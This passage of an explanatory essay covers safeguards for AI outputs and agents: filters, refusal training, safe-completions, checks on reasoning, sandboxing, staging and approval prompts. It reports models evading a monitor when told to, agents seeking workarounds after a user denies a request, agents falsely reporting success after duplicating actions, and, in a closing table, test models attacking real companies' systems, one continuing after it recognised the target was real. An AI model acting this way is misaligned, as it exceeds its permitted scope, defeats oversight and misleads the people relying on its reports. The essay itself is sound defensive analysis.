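s / (s + (1 − s) × q)

If one office in 20 is closing, s is 0.05.

| Share of the other offices it won't discuss | Chance that an office is closing, after a refusal |
|---|---|
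| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

The employee's estimate stays at the original 5% only if the assistant refuses to answer about every office. Occasionally refusing at random protects less, and it protects even less if the assistant decides afresh each time it is asked. If q is 10%, a second refusal about the same office raises the employee's estimate from 34% to 84%.

Uniform refusals deprive people of harmless answers, so the ICO tells public bodies not to use them for everything. It advises them to identify the type of information that needs protection and treat all requests for it alike. A regulator can safely confirm that it holds complaints about banks in general, but perhaps not that it received one about a particular branch last month. Similarly, an assistant that refuses every question about closures can still list the company's offices. It has to decide whether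 to refuse based on the subject of the question, whatever the answer.

The reason given for a refusal can also reveal information. UK law has one exemption for information related to the security services and another for national security more broadly. The ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact* warns that citing only one shows whether the security services are involved. Public bodies may therefore cite both, although only one can apply.

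When a reply fails or stops, OpenAI's API returns a code giving the reason, such as "bio_policy" for a biology rule, "content_filter" for a filter or "max_output_tokens" for a length limit. Developers need these codes to fix problems, but if an application shows them to users, someone testing the filter learns which rule they triggered. The application can instead record the code and show everyone the same message.

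Filters can give away secrets even when they work as intended. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, found that a filter that stops a model from repeating its training data can help an attacker discover what that data contains.

### Advice that stops before its warning

Suppose a chatbot tells an adult with a headache, "Take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every four hours if needed. To avoid an overdose, stop at eight tablets in 24 hours." A filter that reacts to the word "overdose", like the one in Wang and colleagues' example, would cut the reply off before the eight-tablet limit. Someone who followed the first sentence around the clock would take 12 tablets a day, four more than the maximum.

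The full reply was safe, so the filter created the danger. The formula for harm averted leaves this out because it assumes that stopping a reply never makes things worse. Filters that react to single words may be especially likely to cut a reply at the warning, since words like "overdose", "poisonous" and "fatal" tend to appear there.

Stopping the stream mid-sentence can reverse the sentence's meaning. "All the mushrooms in your photo are edible except the white one" becomes dangerous without its last four words. In German, the word for "not" often comes last, so "Öffnen Sie das Ventil nicht" (do not open the valve) becomes an instruction to open the valve if the reply ends one word early.

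A service can avoid this by stopping only at the end of a sentence. Without a buffer, it has to let the current sentence finish, which releases about 13 more tokens on average if sentences are 20 words long. Those extra tokens hardly matter for a pirated article, but they could complete a door code. With a sentence-long buffer like SentGuard's, the service can discard the unfinished sentence instead.

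Stopping at the end of a sentence doesn't help with the paracetamol reply, and arguably makes it worse. It removes the stray words "To avoid an", which might have made the reader suspicious, and leaves a first sentence that looks like complete advice. It would be safer to remove the dosage too, if the reader hasn't reached it yet, or to add a notice that the reply is incomplete and may lack important warnings. The notice doesn't have to give the reason. If the application shows the same notice when a reply reaches its length limit, the reader can't tell from the notice alone that a filter was involved.

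Developers can also tell the model to put limits before instructions. If the reply starts with "No more than eight tablets in 24 hours" and the stream is then cut, the reader still has the limit, even if some of the instructions are missing.

### Commands that lose their ending

A command that is cut short can be dangerous because the computer may run it as if it were complete. On Linux and Mac computers, `rm -r` deletes a folder and everything in it. If an agent tries to delete one month's drafts from a practice folder and the text stops early, the shortened command could delete the whole folder.

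| Command received | What it deletes |
|---|---|
| `rm -r practice/drafts/march` | The March drafts, as intended |
| `rm -r practice/drafts/mar` | Nothing, unless there is a folder called "mar" |
| `rm -r practice/drafts` | The drafts from every month |
| `rm -r practice` | The whole practice folder |

A file path starts with the largest folder and narrows down, so a path that is cut short often covers more files. A database command can also affect more data when it is cut short. "Delete from bookings where year = 2019" removes one year's bookings, but "Delete from bookings" removes all of them.

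Programmers know this hazard from installation scripts. Many projects tell users to download a script and feed it straight into the shell, the program that runs typed commands. nybble41 (2022) explains in *The malicious "rustdecimal" crate*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, that the shell runs the script while it is still downloading. If the connection drops, the shell will try to run the last line it received, even if part of that line is missing.

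The usual remedy is to put all the commands in a function and call it on the last line of the script, so that nothing runs until that line arrives. Windisch, in *Wrap installer in a function*, made this change to the installer for Docker, a widely used tool for packaging software. *The curl* (2026), a guide to safer installation scripts, still recommends it. The function protects only against incomplete downloads, since a malicious script will still run once it has arrived in full.

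Tool calls normally have similar protection because they use JSON, a format in which every opening quotation mark and bracket needs a closing one. If a call breaks off after "practice/drafts", the closing marks are missing, so the application can't parse it. By default, Anthropic's API also holds back each value in a tool call, such as a file path, until it has checked that the value is valid.

Developers can turn this off to receive long documents or blocks of code sooner. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* warns that the fragments then arrive unchecked and that a reply can reach its length limit in the middle of a value. It tells developers to report invalid input back to the model as an error instead of running the tool on it.

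The same page suggests either retrying with a higher limit or repairing the partial input after such a cut. Repair is reasonable for a poem that lacks its last verse, but it can make an incomplete deletion call dangerous. If software adds the missing quotation mark and bracket after "practice/drafts", a harmless fragment becomes a valid command to delete every month's drafts. An application should reject any incomplete call that would change something, even if the call could be repaired.

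Rejecting a call means the model has to write it again. This is quick for a short call, but a 10,000-token document takes over three minutes at 50 tokens a second, and the call will fail again if the limit stays the same.

Stopping between two complete calls can also do damage. Suppose an agent has to pause a shop's online orders, update the prices and then resume the orders. If a filter stops the agent after the first call, the orders stay paused, even though every command that ran worked correctly. OpenAI's API waits for a "safe output boundary" when a user redirects a reply partway through, but the end of a call may still be a bad time to abandon the job.

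## What can be decided before the first token is shown?

A service that decides before showing anything can't leave a reader with half a dosage instruction. It can decide in four ways. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a locked car without the key.

- A request classifier reads the question and either blocks it or passes it on to the model.
- A model with refusal training has learned to decline such questions itself.
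- With whole-reply checking, the model writes its answer, and the service shows it only if a checker clears it.
- A model trained to give safe partial answers leaves out the risky details. It might explain how to find a locksmith and what proof of ownership to bring.

| Method | What it sees | Added delay before the first word | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request classifier | The question and any earlier messages | A fraction of a second | Harmless-looking questions with harmful answers |
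| Trained refusal | The question and the model's own text so far | None, apart from any reasoning | Questions worded to hide their purpose |
| Whole-reply check | The question and the finished reply | The time to write the rest of the reply, plus the check | Harm the checker doesn't recognise, or that builds up over several replies |
| Safe partial answer | The question and the model's own text so far | None, apart from any reasoning | General information that is enough for a specialist |

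### Judging the question alone

A request classifier is fast because the whole request is available before the reply starts. *PGuard* describes a filter that scores the request while the main model processes it. In tests on three models, the filter lengthened the wait for the first token by at most 3.6%, or about a tenth of a second on a three-second wait.

But the question often gives no sign of the harm. The customer who received a neighbour's door code had only asked about a parcel. A specialist who is missing one step of a dangerous procedure may ask a short factual question that could appear on an exam.

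PGuard's developers tested filters on questions of this sort from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions published in 2024, and on SOSBench, a set of hazardous science requests. The table compares the biology scores of seven filters. PGuard, SIREN and NExT-Guard use the main model's internal state, while the other four are separate models. The last column covers requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

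| Filter | F1 on WMDP biology | F1 on SOSBench biology | Sensitive but harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.036 | 0.884 | 7.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.085 | 0.951 | 10.3% |
| WildGuard | 0.111 | 0.929 | 4.9% |
| NExT-Guard | 0.156 | 0.775 | 17.4% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.210 | 0.935 | 4.0% |
| PGuard (version that did best on WMDP biology) | 0.546 | 0.907 | 16.1% |
| SIREN | 0.626 | 0.872 | 22.4% |

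If every question in both sets counts as dangerous, Qwen3Guard-Gen's scores mean it flagged about 4% of the WMDP questions and 91% of the SOSBench requests.

The low WMDP scores don't show that these filters would miss an open request for help with a weapon, and the SOSBench results suggest that they would catch most such requests. WMDP was designed to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to test ways of removing it. Its questions weren't collected from attackers, and it leaves out the most sensitive material. Most people who type a WMDP question into a chatbot are probably studying biology, so a filter that lets it through may well be right.

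WMDP does resemble what the specialist with one missing step might ask, though. A student could ask the same question in the same words, so a filter that flags the specialist will flag the student too. The two filters that did best on WMDP biology wrongly flagged 16% and 22% of the sensitive but harmless requests. NExT-Guard flagged 17% and still scored only 0.156, so accepting more false alarms doesn't guarantee better detection.

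Classifiers also flag more requests than replies in ordinary conversations. On WildChat, a collection of real chats that PGuard's developers treated as harmless traffic, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 10% of requests but only 2% of replies. Some of those flags may have been correct, since users do make harmful requests. But a model can also give a harmless answer to an alarming question, and a classifier that blocks the question does so before there is an answer to check. A request classifier is therefore more useful for choosing which replies to check more closely than for making the final decision.

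### Refusals the model has learned

A model with refusal training can refuse a request without any extra step by the service. Whether it refuses can depend heavily on wording. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's model o3 two versions of a request for the electrical details needed to set off fireworks from a distance. o3 fully answered the version worded like an engineering exercise but refused the one that opened with a question about how to light the material, although both requested the same information.

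Newer models are better at refusing prompts designed to get around their safety training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test with such prompts, written by other AI models. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The gap overstates the progress because the attacking models had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. Still, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra.

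OpenAI found Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests overall, but it refuses more of them in biology. The table shows OpenAI's own biology tests of the model and a separate test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that also included its safeguards. Dual-use requests could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
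| Severe biology requests handled safely (OpenAI) | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use biology requests handled safely (OpenAI) | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless biology requests wrongly refused (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Requests refused that SecureBio wanted refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests refused (SecureBio) | 1.0% | 4.7% |

In SecureBio's test, Astra refused about 17 more of every 100 requests it should have refused, and about four more of every 100 it should have answered.

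Safeguards can hinder legitimate users much more when their work looks like an attack. Security staff sometimes write a program that exploits a flaw to prove that the flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. In OpenAI's test, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the settings that OpenAI offers to approved defenders.

### Reading the whole reply first

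If a service checks the complete reply before releasing any of it, no harmful tokens get out from the replies it catches. The share of harm averted then equals the share of harmful replies caught, as with a long enough buffer. This holds whatever the shape of the harm curve, so the check works even for a three-token door code.

The checker can prevent the harm only if it detects it. Even with the full reply, it may not be able to distinguish the neighbour's door code from a parcel number. It would need a list of the building's door codes or a record of what this customer is allowed to see.

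For other harms, the rest of the reply does help a checker judge it. A checker that reads to the end can detect that the reply mentions a false cure for diabetes only to explain that it is a myth. It also can't cut off the paracetamol advice just before the daily limit is given, because it releases either the whole reply or none of it.

OpenAI uses this method for selected users of its API. It sorts requests by risk, and if a user may be breaking its rules, it can delay streaming while it runs further checks. Streaming begins if the reply passes; otherwise, OpenAI stops the request and "no tokens show up". OpenAI doesn't say how long the delay lasts, but it suggests developers show a loading symbol.

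OpenAI describes the delay as an early and relatively mild measure. When it is highly confident that someone has broken the rules, it blocks the identifier that the developer uses for that person, and it currently can't undo the block. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high-risk level gets a warning email and can lose access to the model, usually after seven days.

OpenAI runs extra checks on some requests about biology or computer security in ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and the API. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the reply may take longer or may not appear. A notice about the check doesn't in itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. OpenAI advises people with a legitimate request to narrow it, leave out technical details they don't need and report repeated mistakes to its support staff. An attacker can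 also narrow a request or leave out details, but OpenAI says that rewording a forbidden request doesn't make it acceptable.

Checking only selected replies keeps the average delay small. Holding back a 500-token reply from GPT-6 Astra adds about ten seconds, so doing this for 1% of replies raises the average wait by a tenth of a second. But the check can't catch anything in the other 99%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how well such a selection can work. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation is about biology, which is easier than deciding whether it is dangerous. A slower reasoning model then judges whether the content is dangerous. In tests, the classifier found 96% of the biology conversations. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous examples, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. If the 96% and 83.8% rates held for the same traffic, the two steps together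 would catch about 80% of the dangerous content.

The slower model may do better in ordinary use than in its test, because the test cases were difficult and included some that had fooled an earlier version. But a smaller share of its flags could be correct, since dangerous content is much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms to miss less dangerous content. A classifier that selects by topic also sends nothing about door codes or diagnoses to the slower model.

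Refusal training and whole-reply checking can each stop harmful replies that the other misses. When biologists tried to get dangerous information out of GPT-5's main reasoning model, the model's training alone kept 92.1% of replies within the rules. If the checker missed 16.2% of the remaining 7.9%, and the errors of the two safeguards were independent, about 1.3% of all replies would break the rules and still get through. But a trick that gets past one safeguard may also get past the other. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past all of GPT-5's safeguards, and OpenAI said it was fixing the problem.

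OpenAI can also pause GPT-6 Astra's replies. A classifier monitors the model's internal state, and if the model seems about to write something harmful, the service stops sending text while a separate check runs. The stream resumes if the check finds nothing wrong. A pause before the first visible token protects as well as an ordinary whole-reply check, provided the second check is correct.

### Training a model to help without the risky part

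OpenAI introduced safe-completions, its method for training partial answers, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The method focuses on whether the model's reply is acceptable, whereas refusal training focused on the user's request. OpenAI made the change because the same request can have different purposes. For example, someone asking about fireworks could be preparing a public display or building a bomb.

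In the first of two training stages, Yuan and colleagues gave a model each request together with the written safety policy, and recorded its reasoning and answer. Another model discarded the unsafe answers. They then trained the new model to produce the same reasoning and answers from the request alone. It learned to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives.

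In the second stage, the model tried out replies and received a reward for each one. One automatic judge scored the reply's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scored its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward was

r = h × s

Here r is a reward, not the number of escaped tokens. A reply can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers a useful alternative. The scores in this example are invented.

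| Reply to the question about fireworks | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full electrical details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safety standards and a list of questions for the manufacturer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with one borderline technical detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the scores discourages both the full details and the bare refusal. But as the last row shows, it can also reward a slightly unsafe reply more than a completely safe one if the unsafe reply is helpful enough.

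Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use. They first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completions model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Its safe replies to malicious requests were also rated more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale, partly because a bare refusal gets the lowest mark.

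They also found that GPT-5's reasoning model was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. Among the unsafe replies to 620 requests related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's and 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful.

Most of these scores came from AI graders at OpenAI, so the company also hired people to compare replies to 2,000 requests without showing them its policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completions model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completions model's reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

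### Do partial answers give too much away?

The best argument for partial answers is that nobody can reliably tell from one question what a person intends. A model that can only refuse or answer in full will either fail everyone with a harmless purpose or help everyone with a harmful one. A partial answer can give a legitimate user most of what they need, and OpenAI's results suggest that it also makes the model's misjudgments less serious.

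The objection is that "general" information can still be harmful. A specialist with eight possible approaches needs only the name of the one that works, and a high-level answer may include it. A person can also combine several partial answers. In 2025 OpenAI considered this risk low for biology, because novices had gained little in a test of its safeguards. The Astra card treats the risk as more serious for computer security, warning that users can combine permitted steps across sessions and accounts into an attack.

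In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested partial answers from 20 models. They created 115 tasks, each with benign, dual-use and malicious versions, and worded each dual-use request in five ways. They then sorted the dual-use replies by type.

| Type of reply | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General answer to the original question | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the question | 19% |
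| Direct answer to the original question | 52% |

General answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. The researchers found that an answer with the step-by-step instructions removed could still explain how something works or where its weak points are. The models did much better when they changed the task. GPT-5, for example, offered a list of questions for the manufacturer instead of a vague account of how to ignite fireworks.

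The figures don't prove that changing the task made the replies safe. Models may give general answers mainly to the riskiest requests, which might have led to harmful replies in any form. The automatic grader was also less reliable on dual-use requests. Its harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.17 on benign requests.

Small changes in wording mattered here too. On average, models answered all five versions of a dual-use request safely in only 53% of cases. In another 25%, some versions got a safe answer and others didn't, so someone who kept rephrasing could eventually get an unsafe one.

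Uppaal and colleagues also investigated why the unsafe replies happened by showing each model the request again and asking how one ought to respond. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model with safe-completions training, recognised more often than not that it should have limited its answer or refused. A model can therefore make the right decision before the first token and still write something dangerous. A check of the finished reply could catch this.

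A provider can also vary how much a partial answer contains. OpenAI trained Astra to withhold more dual-use help under a stricter setting, which OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers risky. This lets OpenAI use evidence from a person's earlier behaviour that a single question doesn't contain, but a legitimate researcher whose account it has wrongly flagged will get less help.

### Reasoning as a head start

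When a model reasons before it answers and the service hides the reasoning, a checker can read it while the user waits. Suppose a model reasons for 20 seconds and has settled on a plan for a dangerous answer after 12. A checker that needs three seconds to read the plan finishes five seconds before the first visible word. This adds no delay, whereas checking the finished reply would add perhaps ten seconds.

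The wait for GPT-6 Astra's first token ranges from about three to 200 seconds depending on the effort setting, so only the higher settings leave enough time for a careful check.

A service loses this advantage if it shows the reasoning as the model writes it, as DeepSeek's chatbot did with its R1 model in January 2025. The user receives any dangerous plan at the same time as the checker, so a refusal at the end comes too late. Refusal and safe-completions training may not keep dangerous details out of the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues scored only the final reply, so the model received no direct penalty for writing such details in its reasoning. A provider can instead check a summary of the reasoning and then show it to users.

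Hidden reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to what the model is about to write. OpenAI tested how well models can control their reasoning by telling them, for example, to alternate capital and small letters in it. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Astra is also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and when researchers told it to evade a monitor, it sometimes succeeded. A provider can use the reasoning to stop some replies early but still needs to check the replies themselves.

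## What does confining an agent's actions add to checking its words?

Checking a model's words prevents harm only if the checker recognises the harm. The call that deleted PocketOS's database contained nothing that would have let a filter recognise it as dangerous, but an access key without permission to delete would have stopped it. Confinement limits what an agent can do, so it can still prevent harm after every check of the text has failed.

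In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that software should let people undo an agent's actions where possible and otherwise limit the possible damage in advance. Later systems develop both ideas further. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. Waiting to judge the result is safe only if a bad result can be reversed or the possible damage is small. For example, someone might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address, but not give it access to their bank account.

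### What each layer stops

| Layer | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| File isolation | Reading or changing files outside an approved folder | Damage inside the folder |
| Network isolation | Contact with unapproved servers | Data sent to an approved server |
| Narrow permissions | Kinds of action the task doesn't need | Misuse of the actions it does need |
| Human approval | Actions a person recognises as wrong | Actions a person approves without reading |
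| Staging | Effects that would become real before a check | Harm the check doesn't recognise |
| Undo or compensation | Lasting damage to things the user controls | Anything outsiders have already seen or acted on |

File and network isolation depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access can send out any secret file it can read, and an agent that can change any file can easily escape the sandbox and get network access.

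Permissions can then limit what the agent can do inside the sandbox. If a user only wants a summary of their inbox, Patil and colleagues suggest letting the agent read email but not send it. They also suggest replacing access keys in the prompt with dummies, so that the model has no real key to leak.

But an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user wanted. Software practitioners described this in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Agents also tend to look for another way when the user denies a request. That is useful if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the action itself.

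### Moving a bicycle repair

Suppose a customer asks a bicycle shop to move a repair from Tuesday to Thursday, and the shop's agent mistakenly picks another customer with the same surname. It edits the workshop's schedule file, then changes the booking in the database and emails that customer to confirm.

| Step the agent has reached | What the shop can withdraw if each step takes effect at once | What the shop can withdraw if the software stages the task |
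|---|---|---|
| Edited the schedule | The edit, by restoring or merging the saved copy | The edit, because the real file hasn't changed |
| Changed the booking | The change, if nobody has taken the Tuesday slot | The change, because the real record is untouched |
| Wrote and sent the email | Nothing, unless the mail service delays sending | The email, because it is still waiting |
| Finished the task | The file and the booking, on the same conditions | The same as without staging, because everything is now real |

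Once the agent has sent the email, the shop can only compensate for it, for instance with a correction and an apology. The order of the steps matters even without staging. If the agent sends the email first and the database change then fails, the customer will arrive on Thursday without a booking.

The drawback of staging is that nobody else can see the changes yet. A mechanic who checks the schedule while the agent is working will still see the old date. For files, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose in *NaSh* to make each change immediately but keep the old version, so a user with enough disk space can undo the change long after the task has finished. As with any late undo, other work may depend on the change by then, such as a second program that needs the one the agent installed.

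For requests to outside services, Gyawali and colleagues fall back on asking the user first.

### When each step is fine but the sequence isn't

An agent investigating a computer outage reads a log that contains an access key, then posts a summary of the log in a team chat. Each step is a normal part of the job, but together they can expose the key to everyone in the chat. A filter that searches the final message for the key may miss it if the agent has encoded or reworded it.

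*AgentRaft* (2026) describes the same danger when an agent reads a file and then uses its contents in an email. Ordinary permissions can't prevent this because, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out, they determine whether the agent may use a tool, but not which information it has may go into the call or who may receive it. The bicycle shop's agent may need a customer's phone number to find a booking, but it has no reason to include that number in an order to a parts supplier.

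Small payments can add up in a similar way. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a system that let small payments through without asking for approval. Splitting a large payment into small ones got past it every time when there was no limit on the total, and never when there was one.

Tracking private information through summaries, queries and messages is much harder than keeping a running total. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes this as the most important technical gap. Individual steps may have their own protections, but no existing framework combines them into a guarantee for the whole task.

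### Cordon checks the whole task

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that delays the effects of an agent's actions until it can check them together.

1. Cordon intercepts each tool call before it runs and records which task it belongs to.
2. Changes to files go into a separate copy, which the researchers call shadow state. The agent reads from this copy, so it can continue as if the changes were real.
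3. Messages and other outgoing effects wait in an outbox. Each entry lists the destination, the content, the earlier results it came from and whether the agent has authority to send it.
4. Cordon checks the files, the outbox and the connections between them against a set of rules. One rule forbids sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised destination. Another limits a person's approval to one action, one destination and a set period.
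5. If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes real and releases the messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the messages.

In the outage example, Cordon records that the chat message came from the summary and the summary from the log, so it can stop the message even if the key no longer appears in its original form. But a summary that leaves out the key has the same history, so this rule may also hold back harmless messages.

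Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. They compared Cordon with their own adaptations of those defences.

| Protection | Stopped in time | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adaptations of existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command added data to the remote login settings. The command's text gave no sign of this, but Cordon ran it on the copy and found the change. In another, a cleanup command deleted an unusually large number of files, which a sandbox would have permitted because the agent was allowed to use the folder they were in.

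The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover. The tests also didn't include attackers who knew how Cordon worked and tried to get around it.

The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds, or 23% longer, when a person approved every request, including the wait for approval. When the person rejected risky actions, it took 23.6 seconds because many runs ended early.

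Agents also used 24% to 28% fewer tokens with Cordon. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stopping unsafe runs early, but that doesn't explain why the saving was largest when every request was approved. All of these tasks were risky, so the times don't show how much Cordon slows ordinary work. On ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. They scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on one benchmark, and 100% in both cases on the other.

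Undoing a failed step took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. With Git's reset and clean commands, it could do so in 12 of 15, because those commands did not restore a changed file permission.

Cordon can protect only the tools it controls. If a plug-in contacts an outside service on its own, Cordon can either refuse to run the plug-in or run it and keep a record, but it can't hold back the effect. Staging is also impractical when the agent needs an outside answer, such as a supplier's delivery date, before it can continue.

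### Looking for an undo before acting

Another approach is to find out how to reverse an action before allowing it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote rules by hand listing which tools reverse which others. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches these rules for a series of actions that would undo the change.

Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores at or near 1, a cancellation that costs a fee scores somewhat less, and a step with no known reversal scores 0. The whole series gets the lowest score of any step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.8.

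This can block the most useful part of a task. Under these rules, the bicycle shop's agent could change the file and the booking but couldn't email the customer, because an email has a lasting effect outside the system.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR improved the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. At the shop, five of the six models did worse, and POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may have had good reason to request.

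Searching for an undo may not have helped at all. In a separate test with one airline model, a version that blocked almost every change gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the researchers never ran the undo steps to see whether they worked. POLAR's results may be more useful for telling a person what they are about to approve than for making the decision.

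### Did the payment go through?

An agent that resends a payment request because it received no answer may charge the customer twice. Li (2026) studied this problem in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using 25,930 simulated runs with nine models. The tasks included charging customers, sending emails and publishing posts, and Li deliberately introduced faults.

| What happened to the request | What the agent was told | How often the six strongest models duplicated the action |
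|---|---|---|
| It worked, but the confirmation got lost | The request timed out | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way | The request timed out | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | The request succeeded | 74% |

The strongest models usually check whether an action worked before they try again, which solves the problem of a lost confirmation. But if the first request is still on its way, the check finds nothing, the agent sends another, and eventually both go through. If the network delivers a single request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check.

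Li proved that careful checking can't solve the problem of slow requests unless there is a known limit on the delay. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time T when a request has been lost, and a completed action takes a further time λ to show up in a check. If the first request arrives after a delay δ, the agent will duplicate the action whenever

δ > T + λ

Until then, an agent can't tell a lost request from a slow one, so if it retries lost requests, it will also retry slow ones.

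The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of repeating the action. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, agents used them in 98% of runs and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first request without a key, and a few came from agents that changed the key when they retried.

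Waiting before checking worked less well than attaching keys automatically. With delays of up to two hours, software that waited as long as an hour before checking avoided duplicates and completed the task in 84% of runs, taking 50 simulated minutes on average. With automatic keys, 94% of runs did so, taking a minute and a half on average.

Agents were less likely to duplicate an action when they had no way to check it. In those cases, they usually asked a person, who could find out what had happened. When they could check, they often trusted an out-of-date result.

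Staging doesn't prevent these duplicates, because they arise after the software releases the request. Cordon attaches a key to each outgoing effect, but the key works only if the receiving service recognises it. Someone has to notice a duplicate before it can be reversed, and agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. The faults in these runs were introduced deliberately, so the rates don't show how often duplicates happen in normal use.

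### People stop reading the prompts

Human approval works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one of the prompts each saw with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which checks commands before they run, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

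The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic was also explaining its decision to replace manual approval with its classifier. But outside studies have had similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully.

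*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions were approved automatically, sometimes because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't describe the code inside the script.

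Asking fewer and clearer questions might help. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. With staging, the bicycle shop's software could ask one question at the end: "Move Anna Berg's repair to Thursday and email her? You can't recall the email." The owner would have a good chance of noticing the wrong name.

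Anthropic's classifier requires even less from the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version that let the agent edit project files without review, because programmers can usually restore them. The classifier checked riskier actions by reading the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't use those explanations to get an action approved.

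That version blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems.

### Four tests that reached the real internet

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*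 added the fourth in September.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the systems looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the fictional target's name and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python code | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
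| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |
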